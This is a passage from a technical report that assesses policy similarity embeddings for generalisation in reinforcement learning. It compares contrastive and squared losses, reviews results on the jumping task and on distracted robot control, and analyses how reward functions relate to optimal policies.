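A larger scale would preserve the differences. At $\beta=1$, negatives at distances of 0.57, 0.95 and 1.92 get weights of 0.43, 0.61 and 0.85. But these differences may not be worth preserving in this task, because they mostly reflect the number of remaining disagreements, as the earlier comparison of two jumps showed.

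At $\beta=0.01$, the only remaining use of the distances is to choose the positive when there is no exact match. Suppose the anchor is five steps before its jump and the other trajectory starts three steps before its own. The nearest states are then those after the jump. One of them becomes the positive with a similarity of about $e^{-95}$, so its share of the total is practically 0 and the pull on it is at its maximum. The other post-jump states are just as near to the anchor, but they count as full negatives. The formula therefore pulls the anchor towards one of a set of equivalent states and pushes it away from the rest. This contradiction need not ruin the embedding, because the same anchor can have an exact match when its task is paired with another training task.

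Errors in the policies interact with the scale in a similar way. If one expert makes a single wrong move 40 steps from now, states that would otherwise be equivalent are $0.99^{40}\approx0.67$ apart, and their similarity is practically 0. The right match usually remains the nearest state, because the error adds about the same amount to all distances from the anchor. However, equivalent states among the negatives now receive full weight instead of being removed. Agarwal and colleagues tested how much such errors matter in a separate experiment with degraded policies.

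This does not necessarily apply to continuous actions. If two robot policies differ by 0.0001 units of torque at every step, the distance between them at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 0.01, which gives a similarity of 0.37. A scale that gives a yes-or-no test in one task can therefore give a graded comparison in another.

### Learning to act at the same time

The agent doesn't first learn an embedding and then a policy. Agarwal and colleagues train a single network on the sum

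$$L=L_{\text{act}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{CME}},$$

where $L_{\text{CME}}$ is the contrastive loss, $L_{\text{act}}$ is the usual loss for imitation or reinforcement learning, and the number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

An encoder turns the screen into a representation that two branches share. One branch computes the agent's actions with a single layer of weights. The other passes the representation through a small network, the projector, and the contrastive loss compares the projector's outputs. This loss and the loss on the actions both adjust the encoder. Because the action layer is so simple, the encoder has to do most of the arranging of states by what the agent should do in them.

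In the jumping task $L_{\text{act}}$ is an imitation loss, so the expert's actions are both the targets for the agent and the data used to compute the metric. The metric adds a comparison between tasks, but no information about the training tasks that the expert's trajectories lack. Imitation alone doesn't require the network to represent two screens alike when the correct action for both is "right", and it treats a screen three steps before the jump the same as one twenty steps before. The contrastive loss separates the three-step screen from the twenty-step one and brings together screens that are three steps from the jump in different tasks.

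After training, the projector and the table of distances are no longer needed. To act in a new level, the agent needs only the screen, without a reward, an optimal action or a PSM distance for that level. The network embeds the new screen according to its visual resemblance to the training screens. If that resemblance is misleading, the procedure cannot detect the mistake, because computing the true PSM distance would require the new level's optimal policy.

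### Matching the distances exactly

An alternative is to train the network so that distances between embeddings equal the distances of the metric. This was the standard approach for reward-based metrics before Agarwal and colleagues, and remains so. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced it as Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), and *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* still describes it as typical. With $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of $x$, the loss is

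$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|-d(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

An embedding that reproduced every distance exactly would keep all the information in the metric. The contrastive loss isn't designed to do this, and such an embedding may not exist. In the jumping task, for example, the PSM distance between a state $k$ steps before the jump and any state after it is $\gamma^k$, and the distance between states $k$ and $l$ steps before the jump, for $k\ne l$, is $\gamma^k+\gamma^l$. The distance between two misaligned states therefore equals the sum of their distances to a state after the jump. In Euclidean space, this requires the point for the state after the jump to lie on the line segment between the other two. This is possible for two states before the jump, but a third would have to lie directly opposite both of them across that point, which is impossible in any number of dimensions.

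The distances fit exactly under the L1 distance between embeddings, which is the sum of the absolute differences of their coordinates. The states after the jump go to the origin, and each number of steps before the jump gets its own coordinate. DBC was designed for L1 distance, but Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, examined the public code of five methods and found that DBC's implementation uses a smoothed stand-in for the Euclidean distance.

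A network could also learn how to measure distance. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, warn against giving it complete freedom, since a flexible enough distance function can reproduce the target numbers by itself and leave the encoder almost untrained. They use

$$\delta(z,z')=\sqrt{(z-z')^\top G(z,z')\,(z-z')},$$

in which a small network chooses a matrix $G$ for each pair of embeddings $z$ and $z'$. The matrix determines how much each direction counts. They also fix its overall scale, so that, apart from a small constant, a pair's distance can shrink below the Euclidean one but can't exceed it. That would be enough for the jumping example: the states before the jump could sit far from one another, and the matrix could shorten their distances to the states after it. Roh and colleagues tested the method with reward-based metrics on simulated robots controlled from images, where it substantially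 improved several existing algorithms.

Even if the distances fit, the squared loss gives equal weight to errors with very different consequences. Placing two equivalent states 0.2 apart adds 0.04 to the loss, and so does placing two states 1.8 apart when they should be 2 apart. The first error can separate a state from its only good match, while the second is harmless. Good matches are also rare. Suppose the block jumps after 20 steps in one trajectory and after 25 in the other, and both have 57 states. Of the 3,249 pairs, only 21 match a state before or at the jump with its exact counterpart. A squared loss averaged over all pairs gives these 21 less than 1% of the weight. The contrastive loss instead treats each of them as an anchor and its positive.

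Agarwal's plots of the learned representations are consistent with this. With the contrastive loss, states at the same distance from the square are close together even when they come from different tasks. This doesn't happen with a squared loss on the same metric, and he suggests this is probably why that version generalised poorly.

Distance matching has further problems when the target distances are estimates. In DBC and its successors, the target for two states is the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between the embeddings of their next states, so the target depends on the network being trained. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) showed that such training may be unstable, with embeddings growing uncontrollably, or may map every state to a single point. Echchahed and Castro list both as weaknesses of DBC, along with its assumption that next states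 follow a Gaussian distribution. PSEs avoid this feedback because their distances come from a fixed table. Their contrastive loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so growth in length can't change the loss.

*Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that when the reward is zero everywhere, embeddings can always collapse, because giving every state the same embedding satisfies the bisimulation loss perfectly. The corridor is a similar case for the policy similarity metric (PSM), since all PSM distances there are 0. A squared loss would move all rooms to one point. The contrastive loss would have no effect, because every negative has weight 0, the positive's share is 1, and the loss is zero for any embedding. The rooms would stay wherever the imitation or reinforcement loss put them. The contrastive loss therefore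 brings equivalent states together only when there are also different states to separate them from.

How much the distance-matching loss contributes to an agent's performance is uncertain. Luo and colleagues tested five methods on 370 configurations of control tasks, with distractions such as random noise and moving backgrounds. They also trained encoders on this loss alone and measured how well they filtered out the distractions. The loss itself had only a marginal benefit. In tasks without images, the most successful method owed much of its advantage to normalising the features and to a separate loss for predicting the next state's representation. All five methods use reward-based metrics and none uses a contrastive loss, so the result doesn't apply directly to PSEs. But PSEs also train the encoder on two losses at once, often with altered copies of the screens, and we can't tell from the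 finished agent's score how much each of these contributed.

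## Do policy similarity embeddings generalise better, and how strong is the evidence?

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues tested PSEs on the jumping task, a linear control problem with misleading inputs, and simulated robots in front of unfamiliar backgrounds. PSEs beat the alternatives on all three, often by a wide margin, but the results don't all support the same conclusion. The metric has to identify which moments in two levels correspond in the jumping task, whereas the way the researchers collected data for the robot tasks had already determined the correspondence. Later work on the robot tasks found that reward-based distances do about as well as action-based ones when both are estimated soundly.

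### The jumping task

Agarwal explains that an agent trained on a few versions of the jumping task struggles when the square is somewhere new. Agarwal and colleagues trained each agent on 18 tasks and scored it by the percentage of the other 268 that it solved. They averaged this score over 100 training runs, each with different random initial weights.

Generalisation depends heavily on which 18 versions the agent trains on. In the "wide" grid they are spread over the range of positions and heights, so most test tasks lie between training tasks. In the "narrow" grid they are bunched together, so the agent has to extrapolate. In the "random" grid they are chosen randomly.

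The main comparisons also used random convolution, a form of data augmentation that passes each screen through an image filter with random weights. The filter changes colours and textures but mostly keeps shapes, so the network can't rely on the exact look of the training screens. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

| | Wide grid | Narrow grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation alone | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
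| Augmentation and π\*-bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Augmentation and PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

On the wide grid, PSEs raised the number of solved test tasks from about 136 to about 233, a gain of 36 percentage points. Random variation in the initial weights can't explain this gain. A percentage has a standard deviation of at most 50 points, so an average over 100 runs has a standard error of at most 5. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most about 7, and the gain is at least five times that.

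The gain is smaller on the narrow grid, at 19 points, and on the random grid, at 12 points, where augmentation alone already does well. PSEs also depend on augmentation, solving only 33.6% of the wide grid's test tasks without it. Even with augmentation, they fail almost half the time on the narrow grid. This is unsurprising, since a new screen's resemblance to the training screens is a worse guide far from the training tasks.

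### Was it the metric or the loss?

The comparison between 87.0% and 41.4% looks like a contest between actions and rewards, but it changes two things at once. The π\*-bisimulation agent learned its embedding with a squared loss, while the PSE agent used the contrastive loss. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also ran the two missing combinations on the wide grid, again with augmentation:

| | Squared loss | Contrastive loss |
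|---|---|---|
| π\*-bisimulation metric | 41.4 | 23.1 |
| Policy similarity metric | 17.5 | 87.0 |

Three of the four combinations did worse than augmentation alone, which scored 50.7%. Action distances scored 64 points higher than reward distances under the contrastive loss, but 24 points lower under the squared loss. The experiment therefore supports pairing action distances with the contrastive loss, but not the general claim that action distances make better representations than reward distances.

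The contrastive loss concentrates on the few exact matches between two trajectories, where most of the useful information in the PSM lies. But it also pulls states towards bad matches, so a metric that picks the wrong match can do more damage under the contrastive loss than under the squared one. This is probably at least part of the reason π\*-bisimulation got worse when the loss changed, though final scores alone can't establish it.

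The jumping task remains the best evidence for the metric itself. Obstacle positions differ between levels, so trajectories reach the jump at different times, and the embedding benefits only if the metric finds the right offset between them. However, a PSM is also very easy to compute in this task, which has two actions, deterministic dynamics and a known optimal policy.

### Colours that matter and features that don't

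Augmentation builds in an assumption about what the agent can ignore, and the assumption may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues made a version of the jumping task in which the agent has to jump over a red square but run into a green one. Random convolution scrambles the colours, which in this version is exactly what the agent needs to know. With augmentation alone, agents solved 6.2% of the unseen red tasks. With PSEs they solved 37.9%. (The green tasks reveal little, because an agent that goes right forever solves all of them.)

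The metric explains why PSEs help. The optimal action in a green task is "right" at every step. In a red task it is "right" until the jump, then "jump", then "right" again. A red state $k$ steps before the jump is therefore at distance $\gamma^k$ from every green state, and the contrastive loss pushes the two apart. The network can only separate them by colour. Where two red tasks differ only in floor height, matching states are at distance 0 and the loss pulls them together. Training therefore encourages the network to keep colour and discard height, without anyone having to specify this in advance.

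Still, the agents solved only 37.9% of the red tasks, about 102 of 268. The experiment shows that PSEs can preserve a distinction that augmentation destroys, but agents that fail on most new levels haven't learned the task robustly.

The linear control problem tests the opposite skill, ignoring inputs that look useful. It is a version of the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. The best action is then a fixed linear function of the state. The agent receives a long list of features instead of the state itself. Some features relate to the state in the same way in every environment, while the rest, the distractors, relate to it differently in each.

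Here is a small case. Suppose the state is a single number $s$ and the best action is $-s$. The agent observes $s$ together with two distractors, which equal $s$ and $2s$ in one training environment and $3s$ and $s$ in the other. A controller that multiplies the three observations by $-p$, $-q_1$ and $-q_2$ is perfect in both environments if

$$p+q_1+2q_2=1\quad\text{and}\quad p+3q_1+q_2=1.$$

Setting $p=1$ and ignoring the distractors works in training, but so does setting $p=-4$, $q_1=1$ and $q_2=2$, and this second controller fails badly when the distractors change. With hundreds of distractors and only two training environments, there are many more bad solutions of this kind.

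Agarwal and colleagues measured the gap between each method's cost in new environments and that of a controller with access to the true state. The gap was about 0.03 for PSEs and between 25 and 33 for the methods they were compared with. This is PSEs' largest advantage in the paper, but the test is also the furthest from the situations in which people want to use them, because everything is linear and the only difficulty is choosing which inputs to use.

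### Robots in front of unfamiliar backgrounds

The Distracting Control Suite is harder and closer to practice. An agent must learn from rewards to control a simulated robot, using images in which a video plays in the background. Agarwal and colleagues used two background videos for training and 30 others for testing. They added PSEs to DrQ, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on slightly shifted copies of each image. The maximum score in each task is 1,000.

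| Task | DrQ | DrQ with PSEs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 747 | 821 | 74 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 582 | 749 | 167 |
| Run (cheetah) | 220 | 308 | 88 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 646 | 779 | 133 |
| Reach a target | 931 | 955 | 24 |
| Walk | 549 | 789 | 240 |

PSEs improved on DrQ's score in every task, by about 20% on average. DrQ already augments images with random shifts, so PSEs provide a benefit beyond that augmentation.

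However, these results depend on a strong condition. The researchers collected the trajectories for the metric by replaying the same sequence of actions under different backgrounds. A robot that starts from the same position and receives the same torques makes the same movements, so frame 40 of one recording shows the robot in the same pose as frame 40 of the other, and only the video behind it differs.

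The PSM distance between two such frames is correctly 0, but the frame numbers would have been enough to match them. In the jumping task, the metric was needed to match the third state of one trajectory to the first state of another. With replayed actions, every state corresponds to the one with the same number, so a contrastive method that paired frames by number, without computing any distances, would have the same positives. The metric would still affect the negatives, by reducing the weight of frames that call for similar behaviour. The comparison with plain DrQ doesn't show how much of the gain comes from this weighting and how much from giving the network pairs of images with the same robot pose.

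Replaying actions exactly also requires a simulator, where a researcher can reset the robot to an exact position and swap the background. A physical robot never repeats a long sequence of movements exactly, and in a new building or game level the old actions may not make sense. These results are therefore good evidence that PSEs can make an agent ignore a background, given matched recordings, but much weaker evidence that the metric finds matches between situations that unfold differently.

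### A state at a distance from itself

The 2021 paper computed the PSM only for deterministic dynamics, using dynamic programming. When the dynamics or the policy is random, computing the metric requires a Wasserstein distance. In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) criticised the usual shortcut for estimating this distance, which is to sample one next state independently for each of the two states and use the distance between the samples.

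The Wasserstein distance pairs possible next states so that the average distance between them is as small as possible, while independent draws pair them at random. When a state is compared with itself, the two next-state distributions are identical, so the Wasserstein distance is 0. But two independent draws can land on different next states, and the average distance between them is then greater than 0. Bertran and colleagues conclude that a distance learned from independent draws isn't a metric, since a metric must put every state at distance 0 from itself.

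This error can change which states are closest, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. Suppose a gust of wind in the jumping task moves the block from state $z$ to a point zero, one or two steps before its jump, with equal probability. From another state $w$, the gust always moves the block to a point after its jump. The best action is the same in $z$ and $w$, and $\gamma=0.9$.

The three possible successors of $z$ are at distances 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from a state after the jump, so the distance between $z$ and $w$ is

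$$0.9\times\frac{1+0.9+0.81}{3}\approx0.81.$$

The distances among the three successors are 1.9, 1.81 and 1.71. Two independent draws from $z$ give each of these pairs with probability 2/9, and the same successor twice with probability 1/3. The estimated distance from $z$ to itself is therefore

$$0.9\times\frac{2}{9}\,(1.9+1.81+1.71)\approx1.08.$$

So $z$ is closer to $w$ than to itself. A contrastive loss that paired each state with its closest match on this basis would pair $z$ with the wrong state.

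The objection doesn't apply to the 2021 jumping results, because without wind each state has only one successor and there's nothing to pair. It also has little force against the robot results, because replaying the same actions removes the policy's randomness. It matters for anyone who wants to use the PSM where neither condition holds.

To fix this, Bertran and colleagues propose reusing random numbers, which they call entangled sampling. A typical robot policy computes each torque from an average, a spread and a random number. Their method uses the same random number for both states, and does the same when a learned model of the environment generates the next states. If the two states are identical, so are the actions and the next states, and every sample gives a distance of 0.

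Shared random numbers don't always produce the cheapest pairing, so in general the method gives an upper bound. Bertran and colleagues prove that the bound is exact when the coordinates of the next state vary independently and the distance is a suitable sum over coordinates. (There is a family resemblance to the replayed actions of 2021, which also made two trajectories share their randomness. But entangled sampling needs only a learned model, and the two states it compares can be in completely different situations.)

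### Reward distances against action distances

The same paper also compares reward-based and action-based distances on the same architecture, which matters more for this report's question. Bertran and colleagues tested each distance with and without entangled sampling. They used the six robot tasks again, with 2 background videos for training and 30 for testing, and made them harder by moving the camera. The table gives each method's average score over five runs. Without entangled sampling, "reward" is Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) and "action" is the PSM-based version, both built on DrQ.

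| Task | DrQ | Reward | Reward, corrected | Action | Action, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 311 | 132 | 735 | 563 | 683 |
| Cart and pole | 229 | 207 | 270 | 248 | 280 |
| Cheetah | 145 | 134 | 146 | 161 | 175 |
| Finger | 293 | 144 | 487 | 348 | 354 |
| Reacher | 613 | 410 | 574 | 680 | 666 |
| Walker | 142 | 150 | 472 | 379 | 364 |
| Average | 289 | 196 | 447 | 397 | 420 |

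Reward distances score slightly higher than action distances with the correction. Without it, action distances score twice as high as reward distances, which would suggest that leaving out rewards is a large improvement. The correction added 251 points to the reward-based method's score but only 24 to the action-based method's.

A likely reason for this difference is that DBC's estimate has more error to correct. It compares the rewards of two sampled actions, so the immediate term is greater than 0 even when a state is compared with itself. The PSM version compares the policy's average actions, which the network outputs directly, so sampling affects only the term for the next state. Part of the apparent advantage of actions over rewards was therefore that they are easier to estimate, which is useful in practice but doesn't show that they define similarity better.

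Bertran and colleagues repeated the test with a network whose hidden layers had 200 units instead of 1,000. The corrected averages were 390 for the reward-based distance and 403 for the action-based one, reversing the order again. They conclude that the two kinds of distance give similar results after correction, which fits their numbers. With five runs per method and standard deviations that sometimes exceed 100 points, a difference of 10 or 30 points in the average means very little.

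The benefit of the action-based distance varies a lot between tasks. For the uncorrected version, the gain over DrQ is 252 points for the ball in the cup and 237 for the walker. For the cart, the cheetah and the finger, it is between 16 and 55 points, within the usual scatter between runs. With the smaller network, the large gains are in the same two tasks. The comparison also somewhat favours the distance-based methods, because the researchers tried several weights for the extra loss and reported the best. DBC reduced the score in five of the six tasks above, and with the smaller network both corrected methods did worse than DrQ on the cheetah, so the researchers overstate their results when they say that no task suffers from adding these distances.

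This should only partly change our view of the 2021 results. Bertran and colleagues call their baseline "DrQ+PSE" in the tables, but the general scheme they describe trains a distance with a squared loss rather than a contrastive one. The PSM did badly with a squared loss in the jumping task. The study is therefore better evidence about the choice between action distances and reward distances than about PSEs as Agarwal and colleagues built them.

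Using rewards also does no harm in the robot tasks. The reward depends on what the robot does, not on the background video, so two images that differ only in the background have the same current and future rewards. A sound reward-based distance between them is therefore 0, as is an action-based one. Agarwal and colleagues' argument against rewards concerned environments where the same behaviour earns different rewards, like the pair of three-state environments where a larger reward in one led to a wrong match. The Distracting Control Suite has no such differences, so we should expect a tie there, and a tie doesn't show which distance is better when rewards do differ.

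The absolute scores also differ between the two papers. Bertran and colleagues ran a version without camera movement, closer to the 2021 conditions, and their DrQ+PSE baseline averaged about 502. In the 2021 paper, PSE agents averaged about 734, and even plain DrQ reached about 612. The two papers must therefore differ in more than their embeddings, so comparing scores across them would be a mistake.

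### How much does a metric loss contribute?

Such disagreements are common in this field. Luo and colleagues cite inconsistent results for the same algorithms as one reason for their large comparison of reward-based methods. The comparison did not include the PSM, but it measured how much other design choices matter, which helps in interpreting a gain like the one in the 2021 robot table.

One of these choices is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a representation to a standard average and spread. DeepMDP, a method that learns to predict rewards and its own next representation without using a state metric, scored 168 on a difficult finger task without normalisation and 926 with it. On a four-legged running task, normalisation raised its score from 381 to 891. The largest gain from PSEs on any robot task in 2021 was 240 points. The tasks and the type of noise differ, so the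 figures aren't directly comparable, but a seemingly minor detail can clearly affect scores more than the method a paper is about. Comparisons within one paper that keep everything else fixed, such as DrQ with and without PSEs, are therefore much stronger evidence than comparisons across papers.

Luo and colleagues also wanted to measure whether an encoder filters out distractions, separately from whether the agent scores well. For each observation they created others with the same task-relevant state and different noise, and compared the average distance to these, $P$, with the average distance to randomly chosen observations, $N$. The "denoising factor" is

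$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{N-P}{N+P}.$$

An encoder that is unaffected by the noise has $P=0$ and a factor of 1. If $P=0.2$ and $N=1$, the factor is 0.67. An encoder that doesn't distinguish noise from substance has a factor of about 0.

By this measure, encoders trained only with the metric loss filtered out some of the noise. But an encoder trained only to predict its own next representation filtered out more, and adding the metric loss generally did not improve it further.

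The finding doesn't apply directly to PSEs, but it suggests a stronger test of them, which would train an encoder on the contrastive loss alone, measure the denoising factor, and compare it with the result of predicting the next representation. Agarwal's two-dimensional plots address the same issue less rigorously. Luo and colleagues note that judging encoders from such plots may not give statistically significant results.

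When Luo and colleagues tested agents on unseen greyscale videos, a popular choice of background in this literature, even a standard algorithm called SAC lost little reward, which left little generalisation gap for a metric to close. Coloured videos caused a much bigger drop. Still images were difficult for every method, and Luo and colleagues suggest that a fixed background doesn't offer enough variety to learn from. An agent that trains with only one picture behind it may not learn to ignore that picture. The replayed recordings of 2021 provided this variety directly, through pairs of images that showed the same robot in the same pose in front of different videos.

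## Does the optimal policy bring the reward back in?

Each robot task had one reward and many backgrounds, so those experiments don't show what happens to the policy similarity metric when the reward changes, but we can work it out from the definition. The metric is computed from the optimal policies, the transition probabilities, a discount factor and a choice of DIST, and the reward function determines which policies are optimal. If only the reward changes, the distance between two states can change when the best action changes in one of them, or in a state that an optimal agent later reaches from them.

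Changing the reward need not change the distance between two states, since the best action may switch in both at once. The reward affects the metric only through the optimal policy, so the remaining question is how much information about the reward the policy carries into the metric.

### Apples, bells and coins

Suppose in state $x$ the agent can go left to get an apple or right to get a bell. In state $y$ it can go left to get an apple or right to get a coin. Either choice ends the run, so the distance between $x$ and $y$ is 0 if the best actions match and 1 if they don't. The table shows this distance and the two reward-based metrics for three reward functions.

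| Reward for apple, bell, coin | Best in $x$ | Best in $y$ | Policy similarity | Bisimulation | π\*-bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | left | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 9, −100 | left | left | 0 | 109 | 0 |
| 0.5, 1, 0 | right | left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The same action leads to the same object in every row, so the dynamics never change. Between the first row and the second, the coin goes from worthless to heavily penalised and the bell becomes nearly as good as the apple. The ordinary bisimulation distance rises from 0 to 109, while the policy similarity distance stays at 0. Between the first row and the third, no reward changes by more than 1, yet the policy similarity distance rises from 0 to its maximum for a single choice.

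All that matters is whether the apple beats the bell and whether it beats the coin. The distance is 1 when the apple's reward lies between the other two, which is the case in two of the six possible orders of three unequal rewards. Reversing the sign of every reward leaves the apple in the same relative place, so it leaves this distance alone: an agent that loves apples and one that hates them give the same result. (In longer tasks, reversing the rewards would usually send the agent to other states and change the distances that way.)

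Because the policy similarity distance ignores the size of rewards, a small change in reward can change it sharply when two actions are almost equally good. With rewards of 1, 0.999 and 0, the distance is 0. Raising the bell's reward from 0.999 to 1.001 increases the distance to 1, while the ordinary bisimulation distance only increases from 0.999 to 1.001.

Changing only the reward can move the metric from 0 to its maximum, so perfect knowledge of the transitions alone doesn't rule out either extreme. This is true of any two environments that share the actions left and right and never end. If every "left" gives a reward of 1 and every "right" gives 0, going left is always optimal, and all states are at distance 0. If the second environment rewards "right" instead, the optimal policies disagree at every step, and every state of one environment is at the maximum distance, $1/(1-\gamma)$, from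 every state of the other.

### Which rewards share an optimal policy?

The metric is the same for all reward functions that lead to the same optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general principle that if a change to the reward leaves an object unchanged, it also leaves unchanged anything computed from that object. To see how much information about the reward the metric retains, we therefore need to know which rewards share an optimal policy.

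Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, runs into the same question from the other side. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a column $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and let $P_\pi(i)$ and $P_a(i)$ be the next-state probabilities from state $i$ under the policy's action and under some other action $a$. As Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition, the policy is optimal exactly when

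$$\big(P_\pi(i)-P_a(i)\big)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

for every state $i$ and every alternative $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is just the policy's value function. The inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

Each of these conditions is linear in $R$, so if two reward functions satisfy them, their sum does too, as does any positive multiple of either. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. To resolve it, they prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by as much as possible, but this is a heuristic that nothing in the behaviour itself justifies.

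Komanduru and Honorio also point out that some policies can't be strictly better than all others under any reward that depends only on the state. For example, an agent with two rooms might be able to stay where it is or swap to the other room. Always swapping is optimal only if each room is at least as valuable as the other, so the rooms must be equally valuable, and then staying is just as good. Rewards that depend on the action remove this restriction, because they can reward the agent for swapping.

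Some changes of reward preserve the optimal policy whatever the transitions are. One is to multiply all rewards by a positive number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, added another, now called potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, with a value of 0 at the end of a run, and set

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

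In the discounted sum over a run, the extra terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. No action can affect that term, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the corridor with a charger, the last three rooms had values of 10, 9 and 8.1. If $\Phi$ is set to the rooms' original values, going right gives a reward of 0 in every room, including the step onto the charger, where $10+0-10=0$. Going left from the room with value 9 gives $0.9\times8.1-9=-1.71$. Going right is still optimal everywhere, but every room now has a value of 0. The policy similarity distances all stay at 0, while the π\*-bisimulation distance between the last two rooms falls from 19 to 0. Other choices of $\Phi$ could give the rooms any values we like.

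### More than shaping

Shaping and scaling don't account for the second row of the table, though. Under rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the agent loses 1 by taking the wrong action in either $x$ or $y$. Under rewards of 10, 9 and −100, it loses 1 in $x$ and 110 in $y$. Shaping leaves these losses unchanged, and scaling multiplies both by the same number, so no combination of the two could turn the first reward function into the second. This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's necessity result, which covers changes that must preserve the optimal policy without any further assumption about the environment, because more changes preserve it when the transitions are fixed.

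Skalse and colleagues give the full set. For rewards that depend on the state and action, their condition comes to this: a new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal actions as the old one exactly when some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$R_2(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Psi(s')\;\le\;\Psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all others. Here $\Psi$ is the new optimal value function. To build such a reward, choose any value for each state, make the old optimal actions achieve it exactly, and make every other action fall short by any positive amount.

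Many reward functions share the same optimal policy. An environment with 50 states and two actions has 100 rewards. If each state has one best action, we can choose 50 state values and 50 shortfalls (the amounts by which the other action is worse), which gives 100 free choices. The policy therefore doesn't determine any individual reward, only which action falls short in each state. Shaping and scaling together give only 51 free choices. In such an environment, small enough changes to the rewards also leave the optimal policy unchanged, though how small depends on the smallest shortfall.

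The reward can vary even more without changing the distance between a particular pair of states, because the metric only uses the states that optimal agents visit from there. Suppose the corridor room worth 9 has a side door that gives a reward of $b$ and ends the run. Any $b$ below 9, however negative, leaves the optimal path unchanged. If $b$ is above 9, the robot should take the door, and the room's distance from rooms where going right is still best jumps to at least 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards inferred from optimal trajectories. Rewards in unvisited states can vary greatly, as long as they don't make it better for the agent to leave its path.

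However, rewards that have the same optimal policy in familiar environments can have different ones in a new environment. Add a state $z$, with the bell on the left and the coin on the right. Rewards of (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) for apple, bell and coin both make left the best action in $x$ and $y$. In $z$, left is best under the first reward and right is best under the second, so the distance between $z$ and $x$ is 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat this as the central difficulty in applying an expert's behaviour to a new environment, because rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well may require different policies there. The optimal policy for the familiar states doesn't determine which of these rewards is correct, so the metric also needs a policy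 for $z$.

### When several actions are equally good

Agarwal and colleagues assume that each environment has a unique optimal policy, they say without loss of generality. That is true if the only goal is to earn reward, since all optimal policies earn the same amount. But the assumption does lose generality for the metric, because the metric compares optimal actions, and these can differ from one optimal policy to another.

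Let the apple and the bell both be worth 1 and the coin 0. Both directions are then optimal in $x$, while only left is optimal in $y$. If the agent goes right in $x$ with probability $p$, the distance between the states is $p$, so every number from 0 to 1 is a policy similarity distance for this one reward function. A training algorithm would settle on some $p$, but which one might depend only on the network's initial weights.

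Ties aren't confined to contrived cases. In the jumping task, the metric merges the states after the jump only because the optimal trajectories all go right there, although either action would do. Suppose instead that the policy for each level made an arbitrary choice between right and jump in every such state. Two states with 20 steps left would then disagree half the time, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the average distance between them would be

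$$\tfrac12\,(1+0.99+\dots+0.99^{19})\approx9.1.$$

The starting states of the two jumps compared earlier were only 1.92 apart, so meaningless disagreements after the jump would outweigh the meaningful ones before it. The metric works in this task partly because a person wrote down the optimal rule and broke all the ties in the same way, which the reward function didn't require.

One fix is to always use the policy that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions. This is a special case of what Skalse and colleagues call a maximally supportive policy, one that gives every optimal action some probability. The metric then has a single value again, 0.5 for the tied $x$ and $y$. But that number doesn't show that copying works better in one direction than the other. An agent that copies $y$'s policy in $x$ goes left, which is optimal there, whereas an agent that copies $x$'s policy in $y$ will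 be wrong half the time.

Another idea is to count two states as identical if they share at least one optimal action. The resulting distance isn't a pseudometric, because it breaks the triangle inequality. A state where left and right are both optimal would be at distance 0 from a state where only left is optimal and from a state where only right is optimal, but those two states would be at distance 1 from each other.

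### Policies that keep some randomness

Many reinforcement learning algorithms deliberately avoid committing to one action. They add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and so give up a little reward to keep exploring. The size of the bonus depends on a temperature $\tau$. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain, the best policy under this modified objective chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing optimally, with entropy bonuses included. With two actions whose values differ by $g$, the better one has probability

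$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

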